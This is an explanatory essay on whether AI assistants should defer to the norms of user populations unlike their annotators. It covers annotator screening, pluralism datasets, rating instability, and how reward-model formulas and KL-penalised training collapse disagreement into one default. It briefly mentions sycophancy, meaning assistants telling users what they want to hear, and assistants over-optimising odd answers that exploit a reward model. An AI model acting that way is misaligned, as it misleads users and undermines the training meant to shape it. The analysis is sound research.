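# Should a Deployed Assistant Defer to the Preferences of an Unfamiliar User Population?

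## What would it mean for an assistant to defer to a population it was not trained on?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text, which a company has trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. The company usually offers one model, or a small family of them, across much of the world. How the model answers depends heavily on which answers a limited set of people judged helpful, polite, safe or true during training. Many users come from countries, professions or age groups that supplied few or none of those judgments. Some of them have different expectations about how to speak to a boss, how much risk to mention, or who has a say in a marriage. An assistant *defers* to such users when it changes its answer to fit their expectations or wishes.

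### Where an assistant's habits come from

The model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It can then imitate almost any writer but has no settled way of treating a user. The company next recruits *annotators* to compare or score model answers. An annotator typically reads a question with two or more answers and marks the best one. The company uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

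Preference training can instil habits that nobody wrote down as rules. If annotators tend to mark down medical answers that lack a warning, the assistant learns to add warnings for nurses as well as for worried parents. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' rankings supply the "human preferences" used in training, but project managers and the clients who order the data often choose which values come first. A cautious habit may therefore come from the instructions annotators were given rather than from their own taste.

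Companies also train on written rules. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a document it calls a constitution. Fortune (2026) describes how the model uses its principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, so that AI feedback replaces some human rating. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains its models to follow a public rulebook, the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. Written rules make a developer's choices easier to inspect, but particular people still draft them, and the model interprets a general word like "respectful" using what it learned about respect from its training text and raters. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

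### Defaults, norms and preferences

A *default* is what the model does when nothing in the conversation indicates that it should do otherwise. In the *Model Spec* (2025), the version before the rewrite, OpenAI defends defaults because they make the model predictable. A model asked for code could reasonably explain its work in detail or just provide working code, and users are better off if it does not choose anew each time.

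OpenAI classifies its defaults by what can override them. Hints, such as the user's history or the nature of the request, can override a "guideline"; for example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this ordering fundamentally unchanged. This matters here because users rarely begin by explaining their community's norms, such as its view of seniority, and the model often has only hints of their nationality or profession.

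An *unfamiliar population* is a group of users few or none of whom provided the judgments that shaped the model. A population can be unfamiliar in this sense even if the model's training data contains plenty of information about it. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages about Japanese office etiquette can describe that etiquette well but still give advice in a way shaped by raters who have never worked in a Japanese office. Researchers often look for such gaps by comparing a model's answers with national responses to the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of moral, religious and political attitudes.

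A *norm* is a group's shared expectation about what is appropriate, which individual members may reject. A *preference* is what a particular person wants, whether or not it matches the norm. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) give the example of a user who values honesty and asks whether to correct a coworker in public, in a place where people expect indirect feedback. They write that a model can "over-culturalize", enforcing a generalised norm on someone who departs from it, or make the opposite mistake and "over-personalize", treating the stated preference as sufficient and ignoring the surroundings in which the user has to act on it. In their five-country human study, participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own culture. That is some reason to doubt that an outsider's description of a country's norm reveals much about an individual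 user.

*Deference* means giving a different answer than the model otherwise would because of the user's or the group's norms or preferences. An assistant that quotes Japanese tax rates to a taxpayer in Japan is only being accurate, and one whose default happens to match what the user's community expects is not deferring either. Deference can happen through *personalisation*, which adapts answers to an individual from statements, history or inferred traits, or through *localisation*, which adapts a model to a country's language, law and norms. *Pluralistic alignment* is the wider project of training or designing models to serve people with differing values rather than one averaged preference. *Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and a good part of the difficulty is that it can look the same as considerate deference from the outside.

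A *floor* is the set of commitments, such as accuracy and the safety of third parties, that no user's or group's preference may override. People disagree about what it should include, and developers' fixed limits only partly match it. The "root" rules in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, which no customer or user could lift, mostly concerned catastrophic risk, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. The rule against lying was a user-level default, which ranked below the root rules.

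### Whose wishes, and about what

The individual user is the obvious party to defer to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to respect a user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". The user also belongs to a group, such as a nation, congregation, profession or generation. There may also be an *operator*, a business or institution that builds a product on the model and can instruct it, such as a hospital that offers an assistant to its ward staff. A government can make demands through law, and it can also be a partner or customer. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pilot of a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia and reports that governments want systems they can build with OpenAI, not just a translation into their language.

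The developers' schemes do not give these parties equal standing. Anthropic names itself, operators and users as the three "principals" Claude serves. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then developers (its word for operators), then users. A group as such cannot issue an instruction in either scheme. Its norms can influence a response when a member mentions them, when an operator includes them in its instructions, or when the model guesses them. OpenAI's October 2026 Spec adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but the model must still work out which group's norms are relevant.

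It also matters whether the assistant would change the *form* of its response, meaning tone, politeness and framing, or the *substance*, meaning the advice, judgment or facts it gives. Advice and facts need separate treatment because the same facts can justify different advice for people in different positions. Effects on third parties are a separate issue because those people are not in the conversation and their preferences never reach the model.

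In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The approved answer describes a traditional council of elders, explains why communities value it, and mentions that some rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer is curt and adds that modern courts should probably take over. The remark about courts is a judgment, so removing it changes the substance of the answer as well as its courtesy.

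OpenAI lets localisation in ChatGPT affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". This rule is clear enough about tone and facts, but it gives little help with advice, which is what people mostly want when they ask how to handle a manager or a child.

Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from the people whose interests it should take into account. Ziems and colleagues call people in the second group indirect stakeholders, and give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patient may never see the system, but its mistakes can still harm them.

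### Four cases

Suppose an office worker in Japan asks an assistant how to tell a superior that he is wrong. The assistant's default is to recommend a short, direct statement of the error with the evidence attached, but the worker's colleagues would expect a subordinate to raise it privately and indirectly. If the assistant defers to the group, it might suggest asking for a word after the meeting and phrasing the correction as a question; otherwise, it would draft the direct statement. The difference is mostly one of form, but it becomes one of substance when the norm affects whether to speak up at all, or whether to go through a more senior colleague first. The user's own wishes are also unknown. He may have asked because he is tired of hinting, or he may be a foreigner who wants to learn how his colleagues do it. In a relevant passage of the October 2026 Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI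 tells the model to help users reflect, and not to treat its forecast of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of a drug without warnings. Deferring means giving the figure, the interval and the maximum as tersely as a colleague would. Not deferring means giving the same figures along with advice to consult a doctor or pharmacist. The group here is a profession, and its norm rests on training that the general public lacks. Askell and colleagues lend some support to deferring when they warn against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" and write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. But some warnings contain facts, for instance that patients with poor kidney function need less of the drug, and a request to drop "warnings" does not separate these from padding. The risk also falls on the patient rather than the nurse. In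 an ordinary chat window the assistant cannot check that the user is a nurse, but a hospital acting as operator could tell it that all its users are clinical staff.

A parent might ask an assistant for help stopping an adult daughter from marrying outside the faith. The community's norm may support the request, so deferring to either the user or the community would favour helping. Full deference would mean accepting the goal and helping the parent pursue it through a letter, a talk with a religious leader, or family and financial pressure. An assistant that keeps its default might say that the choice is the daughter's and encourage the parent to accept it. Intermediate responses include helping with a letter that explains the parent's objections and leaves the decision to her. The phrase about a user's "own life and purview" does not resolve the matter, because people disagree about whose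 purview a marriage falls under, and many families regard it as a joint decision. The daughter also belongs to the community but may reject its norm, and she is not part of the conversation.

When a user asks about a historical event whose facts his government disputes, an assistant that defers to the government would repeat the official version or decline to discuss the event. One that does not defer would report what the evidence supports and mention that the government denies it. The 2025 Spec includes an example about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that discussion of them remains heavily censored in China. OpenAI rejects both a flat refusal and a pleasant account of the square as a site of national celebrations, which leaves out the killings even if every statement in it is true. An assistant can therefore defer by omitting facts.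 The user may not want to hear what his government wants him to hear, since he may believe the official version or may be asking because he doubts it. Newsroom America reports that under the October 2026 rules, users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear.

### Why neither blanket rule works

A rule of always deferring fails in the daughter's case. If the parent's community approves of taking away her passport or threatening her fiancé, the assistant must help plan it, harming two people who didn't ask for its help. In the case of the disputed event, the rule is incomplete, because the government wants one account and the user may want another. Somebody has to rank the parties before the assistant can apply it. If the government comes first, the user may get a false answer to a sincere question.

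An assistant that never defers fails in more ordinary ways. The worker in Japan who takes the direct draft into a meeting may embarrass his superior, damage his own standing and still fail to get the error fixed. A question asked in private could convey the same correction just as accurately. The nurse has to search for a number among sentences written for a different reader.

A rule of never deferring also favors particular people's norms, because the assistant's default came from annotators with their own ideas of a good answer, managers who told them what to reward, and employees who wrote the rules. If the assistant keeps to its default with the worker in Japan, it follows those people's norms about how to contradict a boss.

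## Who rates the answers, and do different annotators prefer different ones?

The fullest public record of who trained an assistant dates from 2022. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The sample is small (22% is about four people), but it suggests that the model's habits don't simply reflect the tastes of Californians.

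### Screening for agreement

OpenAI had screened these contractors, so their nationality is less informative than it might seem. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking and looked for candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. A Bangladeshi contractor who passed had therefore shown some ability to rank answers as OpenAI's staff would. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) quotes the researchers as saying they were "aligning to our preferences".

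OpenAI also gave the contractors written instructions, which told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For borderline cases in that evaluation, the instructions asked which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the ratings could depend on a contractor's own idea of good service. The trained contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate, unscreened group that OpenAI hired to test the model agreed slightly more often.

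Anthropic took a looser approach in its early work. According to Coyne, its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and removed only a few for very poor work. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that these workers were largely white and that the agreement rate was 63%, where choosing randomly between two answers would produce 50%. Anthropic's workers judged different conversations and had more freedom to interpret the terms, so the gap between the two companies does not show that Anthropic's workers were more careless.

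Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which of three jobs they are giving annotators. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge, as InstructGPT's contractors mostly did. They may supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the *authority* to make decisions that bind the company, because they represent the public.

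What makes an annotator pool bad depends on what the company uses it for. If annotators only extend the designers' judgment, the method doesn't require them to resemble the users, but the designers are then responsible for the result. A company that wants evidence of what Indonesians find offensive needs a sample of Indonesians. If it wants evidence of what harms people, it needs annotators placed to notice different harms, whether or not the pool is representative of the population. Coyne also warns that a company can select judges who agree with its own staff, then present its model's values as those of independent human judges. This makes people who had little say appear responsible for those values.

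### What developers disclose now

The public knows much less about who trains current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Twelve of its criteria concern how a company acquires its data, and three of those concern data made by people: who supplies it, what instructions they receive, and how workers are paid, located and protected. OpenAI met 8% of the twelve, Anthropic 25% and Google 33%. The twelve also cover topics such as web crawling and licensing, so these percentages do not measure openness about annotators alone.

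Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, gives Anthropic zero on all three criteria about human data. Anthropic said that it used internal teams and outside vendors and that further details were proprietary. It published wellbeing standards for crowd workers but not their pay rates or locations. It had also published annotation instructions with earlier research, but the assessors could not establish whether it still used them. IBM met all twelve data criteria, so companies in the industry can disclose this kind of information. Wan and colleagues note that Meta used to disclose its instructions for creating data but no longer does.

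Disclosures from 2026 add little about who rates the answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document on Claude Opus 5 in the European Union's format, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material without describing who expressed the preferences. It does state that training may also draw on the behaviour of users who send feedback or allow the use of their chats, and of Anthropic employees who try internal versions. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, mentions workers on "data work platforms" who select preferred answers, but not where they live.

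Even a perfect score on the index requires naming only those countries where at least a quarter of a source's workers live, and doesn't require reporting the workers' age, religion or profession. An outsider therefore cannot check whether any nurses or Japanese office workers helped to rate a current model.

### From annotators to authors

Annotators' backgrounds matter less where written principles and AI feedback replace their ratings. Coyne observes that in ordinary preference training, the criterion is often so vague that it reflects hardly any of the designers' preferences. An annotator applying the criterion "avoid harm", for example, has to decide what harm is. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, which the designers make specific enough to include some of their own preferences.

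If annotators have taught a model to add medical warnings, a company can write a principle against needless caveats without persuading any of them. The model then determines which caveats are needless. To find out whose views shape its answers, we now have to ask about the employees who wrote the principle and the many unknown writers from whom the model learned what "needless" usually means.

A company can let outsiders choose the principles for its model. Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI, does this with a group chosen to be representative, and OpenAI's 2025 public survey on model behaviour had a related aim. But the members of such a group can agree on the word "respectful" without agreeing on how a subordinate should contradict a manager, so the model still has to decide that from its own interpretation of the word.

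### Three attempts to measure disagreement

Companies publish little about their annotators, so most evidence on whether different people prefer different answers comes from datasets that researchers built to study the question. Google researchers released DICES in 2023 to study disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 raters in the United States, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, all judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. A typical safety dataset has only a few ratings per item, too few to tell a split between groups from one or two stray votes. Analyses of DICES found that ethnic groups differed in how readily they called a conversation unsafe, and that the effect of gender depended on ethnicity.

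PRISM, from 2024, covers more of the world. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, held about 8,000 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies on a scale up to 100. Its designers steered many of the conversations towards values and controversial subjects, and recorded each participant's background and stated preferences. They found that the ranking of the models depended on which participants and conversations were included. PRISM is better suited to showing that people differ than to estimating what a given nation prefers, since it has an average of 20 participants per country, and many countries have fewer.

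*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used much larger national samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. The researchers had edited three of the answers so that two took opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model.

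Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers scored a choice at the secular or self-expression end as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5 and a choice at the opposite end as 0, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries the scores clustered around 0.5, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

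The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models and had another model, GPT-4o, place the answers on the same scales. GPT-4o had been right about the hand-edited answers 80 to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model's score fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model score on each scale. When the requests were in Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

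The study's design makes the models' position more certain than the spread among people. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions. If these split evenly, someone who chose at random among the three edited answers would average 0.5 on each dimension, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some random choosers would land in every corner. The models' scores are averaged over all the requests, which makes them look steadier than people's. The main analysis also excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, including some cases where people were content with what a model normally produces. These limitations make 41% an inexact measure of how many people current models suit, but they don't explain why models from different companies cluster in the same corner.

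### Annotators can only choose what they see

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model produces four secular replies, a religious annotator can only pick the least bad one, and the company learns nothing about the preference for a religious reply, however many religious annotators it recruits.

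The answers that annotators choose between often include no traditional or survival-oriented option. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness of the model's word choice did not reliably broaden the range of values in its answers. Standard training methods therefore failed to learn people's preferences on these dimensions, even from PRISM, whose candidate answers came from 21 models.

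Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values when the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Unlike a vote alone, an explanation can show whether someone rejected an answer for its values or its length.

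### Group or individual?

Group averages differ in several of these datasets, but that doesn't mean a model can predict a person's preferences from their group. In 2023 Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic comments, and found that adding information about the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier estimated in 2024 that demographic, social and behavioural variables together accounted for less than 10% of the variation in a range of subjective annotation datasets.

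These results are compatible with the group differences in DICES, because two groups can have different average ratings while their members' ratings overlap almost completely. A small difference in averages may matter to a company deciding how cautious its product should be for a whole country, because it affects many people, but it barely helps an assistant guess one user's wishes from her nationality. However, most of the studies with weak effects concern toxicity and similar labels rather than advice about marriage or seniority, where national norms could plausibly matter more. Borah and colleagues did study everyday social norms, and their participants disagreed most about their own cultures.

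The variation in ratings that demographics don't explain includes error as well as individual taste. Suppose group membership accounts for 10 units of variation, lasting differences between individuals for 40, and momentary whim or inattention for 50. Demographics then explain 10% of all the variation but 20% of the lasting part. A weak demographic effect therefore doesn't show that individual preferences are strong, unless someone has measured how much a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

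### Ratings that do not hold still

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) attempted that measurement in *Position* and concluded that many ratings are not preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, they found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safeguards and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

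Estimates of how often annotators are inconsistent with themselves depend on the method of counting. The researchers call a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same annotator scored two near-identical items at least 15 points apart. About 20% of PRISM pairs were inconsistent in the main analysis, but about 55% were in the robustness checks, which used a far larger pool of pairs. The figure for PluriHarms was 36%, but more than half of those pairs contained two requests that the researchers themselves considered unequal in harm, so some difference in ratings was to be expected. Where they judged the requests equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This last figure is less affected by real differences in harm, but it is based on only three pairs of requests.

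They then tested whether instability changes the overall verdict. For each annotator, they compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings. Annotators with less variation within themes rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt, in which 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. It does not show how these counts yield 18.6%. Both results suggest that a small panel's verdict depends a good deal on which annotators are included.

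The excluded annotators were not necessarily unreliable. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in seriousness, so someone who judges each privacy question on its details will give more varied ratings than someone who considers nearly all of them harmful. That variation counts as inconsistency on this measure, though the first person may be just as thoughtful. The filter may therefore remove annotators with a more permissive outlook as well as unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

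If people err independently and in no particular direction, their errors blur a real difference between two large groups but do not create one. In small samples, such errors can easily create a difference, so comparisons between countries with a few dozen participants each call for caution. In PluriHarms, demographic traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so inconsistency was not concentrated in one group. This does not tell us whether the groups prefer different answers.

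Errors that members of a group share are harder to deal with. One group may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their scores will differ even if both would choose the same answer in practice. Working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes what raters reward, and that colleagues under the same conditions may change together, but they have no data yet. If a company's Filipino raters all worked night shifts for one vendor while its American raters worked from home, a difference between the groups might be due more to working conditions than to country, and collecting more ratings under the same arrangement would not remove it.

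Zhang and colleagues' participants chose between concrete answers, which avoids some of the trouble with abstract words. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices are often stable when one answer is clearly better. They are less confident that choices about contested values are stable, and those values are where an unfamiliar population is most likely to differ.

They recommend showing annotators some of the same items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. Repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. A study would need such repeats from people in several groups, working under similar conditions, to separate a group's norms from its members' passing judgments. It would also need to check that they understand the question the same way.

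## How does training turn disagreeing annotators into one default?

Companies usually pool comparisons from many annotators before training a reward model. For each comparison, the model receives a question, two answers and which answer was preferred, but no information about who chose it. It must give each answer a single score, however much the annotators disagreed.

### From choices to scores

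Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is a logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, so one person's ranking of nine supplied 36 comparisons.

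The formula suits a single judge who wavers when two answers are close. An example with invented numbers shows what it does with a divided group. A user asks how to correct a boss, and annotators compare a direct answer with an indirect one. Seventy percent of the annotators choose the direct answer with probability 0.9, and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.2. The direct answer then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. This gap represents a mild preference for directness that none of the annotators holds.

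*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion they had in mind, such as whether "better" meant more helpful or less harmful. Information in the user's question is not hidden. If a user mentions working in Tokyo, the reward model can in principle score the indirect answer higher, provided that it learned from similar questions that annotators judged with Tokyo in mind.

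### From scores to behaviour

The company next trains the assistant to write answers that score well. The reward model is only a rough guide, and an assistant trained too hard against it can learn to produce odd answers that happen to score highly. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the assistant as it was before this stage:

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

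The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. The penalty weight, β, sets how heavily that difference is penalized. This objective has an exact solution: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). With only two answers, training multiplies the odds between them by e^(reward gap/β).

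In the illustration, suppose that the reference model gives the two answers equally often and that β is 0.1. After training, the odds in favour of the direct answer are e^8, or about 3,000 to 1, so the assistant gives it more than 99.9% of the time, although almost a third of the pooled choices favoured the indirect answer. Even if the reference model had given the direct answer only 1% of the time, training would raise that to about 97%.

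A penalty weight of 0.1 is realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. It also shows that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same solution. If the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, a weight of 0.01 turns a 51–49 split among annotators into roughly 98–2 in the assistant's answers, while a weight of 1 would reproduce the original split.

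In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and prove that it can occur even when the reward model represents the annotators' preferences perfectly. Companies may stop training before the end point that the formula describes, which softens the effect. Still, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

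Some of this sharpening is useful. If the dissenting choices were mistakes, the majority answer is better, and an assistant that reproduced the mistakes 31% of the time would be worse for everyone. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's early data, where much of the disagreement between annotators was probably random. Matching the split would also do little for people whose preferences really differ. If an assistant omitted warnings at random in a third of its answers, a nurse who wants none would still get them in the rest.

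The more serious problem appears when the users differ from the annotators. Suppose the company deploys the assistant in a country where only 10% of people resemble the first group of annotators and 90% resemble the second. Users there would choose the direct answer in 27% of comparisons (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), but the assistant gives it to them nearly every time.

### A vote by average win rate

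With two answers, pooling favours the one that wins more comparisons, but with more than two, it is less obvious which should rank highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training on pooled comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer drawn from the candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

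A second invented example shows that the rule can give the highest reward to an option that isn't the majority's first choice. Annotators compare three ways of correcting a boss: a blunt statement, a question asked in private, and a hint passed through a senior colleague. 55% rank them in that order, while the other 45% put the private question first, the hint second and the blunt statement last. The blunt statement beats each rival 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.55. The private question beats the blunt statement 45% of the time and the hint every time, so its count is 0.725 and it gets the highest reward.

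Here the rule protects the minority, because it favours answers that few people strongly reject. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes the usual complaint that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The rule protects only people who took part. In an office where most people would go through a senior colleague, the hint might be the best advice, but it scores 0.225 because no annotator ranked it first.

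A Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority saves a few seconds of reading, and some poorer students miss information they need to pay for college. Averaging the benefit to each student would favour mentioning the grant, but the comparisons don't record the size of the benefit.

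Better statistics cannot fully fix this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with just two annotators who value answers differently, no method can always recover their average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. An even split might mean that nobody cares, or that two halves of the population strongly want opposite things. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to distinguish these cases, while one is not. But giving more weight to stronger preferences is risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because the people with the most extreme preferences would gain the most influence.

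The outcome also depends on which answers the annotators see. If the model had written nine near-identical versions of the private question, each would win only about half its contests against the other eight. Each version's Borda count would fall to 0.545, and the blunt statement would win. Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward training is vulnerable to such near-duplicates. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same advice, so this vulnerability adds to the problem Zhang and colleagues found with candidate answers that share the same values.

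Annotators can exploit the rule too. If the 55% in the example pretended to like the private question least, its count would drop to 0.45 and their favourite would win. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but a government or campaign group invited to supply ratings might.

Companies can change the voting rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues write that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the size of the majority as noise. This produces Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win and would put the blunt statement first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result, that training respects majority winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

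Whether to discard the size of a majority depends on the annotators' job. Coyne argues that a simple yes or no is often suitable when annotators stand in for the designers, because their disagreements can count as noise. If the company wants to learn a community's standards, it also needs to know what proportion of annotators took each side.

### New annotators from the same pool

A reward model has to work for people whose choices were not in its training data. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating the process for each group. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the left-out contractors, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The contractors agreed with one another only slightly more often than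 the models predicted their choices, so there was little room for improvement.

This is good evidence that the reward models had not just memorised individual tastes. It is much weaker evidence about a new population, because the left-out contractors had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions as the others. OpenAI's separate group of unscreened workers preferred the finished assistant to the older GPT-3 about as often as the trained contractors did, but they came from the same vendors, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues call for work on broader groups of users.

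The first illustration shows how a reward model can pass such a test and still fail abroad. If the company divides those annotators at random into five large groups, about 70% of each group will favour directness. A reward model trained on four groups will favour the direct answer and match about 69% of choices in the fifth, with no drop from the four it was trained on. In the country where only 10% favour directness, it will match 27%.

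The company could not detect the problem from the pooled data, because a pool in which every annotator chose the direct answer with probability 0.69 would produce the same reward gap and the same test result. To tell the two pools apart, the company would need to record who made each choice. To predict the result abroad, it would also need to know how people there choose, which it cannot learn from a pool that excludes them.

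### Tests across countries and groups

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with different groups of Americans. It gave the models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and converted their scores for the options into a distribution of opinions. Some models matched the public much better than others, but they tended to match the same groups well or badly. Their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The models best matched Southerners with less formal education, which does not fit the common picture of models that share the views of educated coastal liberals.

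Elle also told the reward models which group to answer for. This rarely brought their scores closer to that group's opinions, and most models did better without it. A user who mentions her background may therefore not shift a reward model's scores in the right direction. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a high score for a survey option is only indirect evidence of how a model would score advice.

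Average results can hide opposite errors. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and found that leading ones favoured answers that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical answers about gender and profession. These tendencies partly cancelled out, so overall bias scores were near zero.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test by country. It uses the PRISM conversations to check how often two existing reward models scored a participant's preferred answer higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The newer model, Tülu 3, averaged 62.6% across seven countries, with 68.8% for Canada and 51.6% for Mexico. The older OpenAssistant model averaged 58.6% and also scored 51.6% for Mexico.

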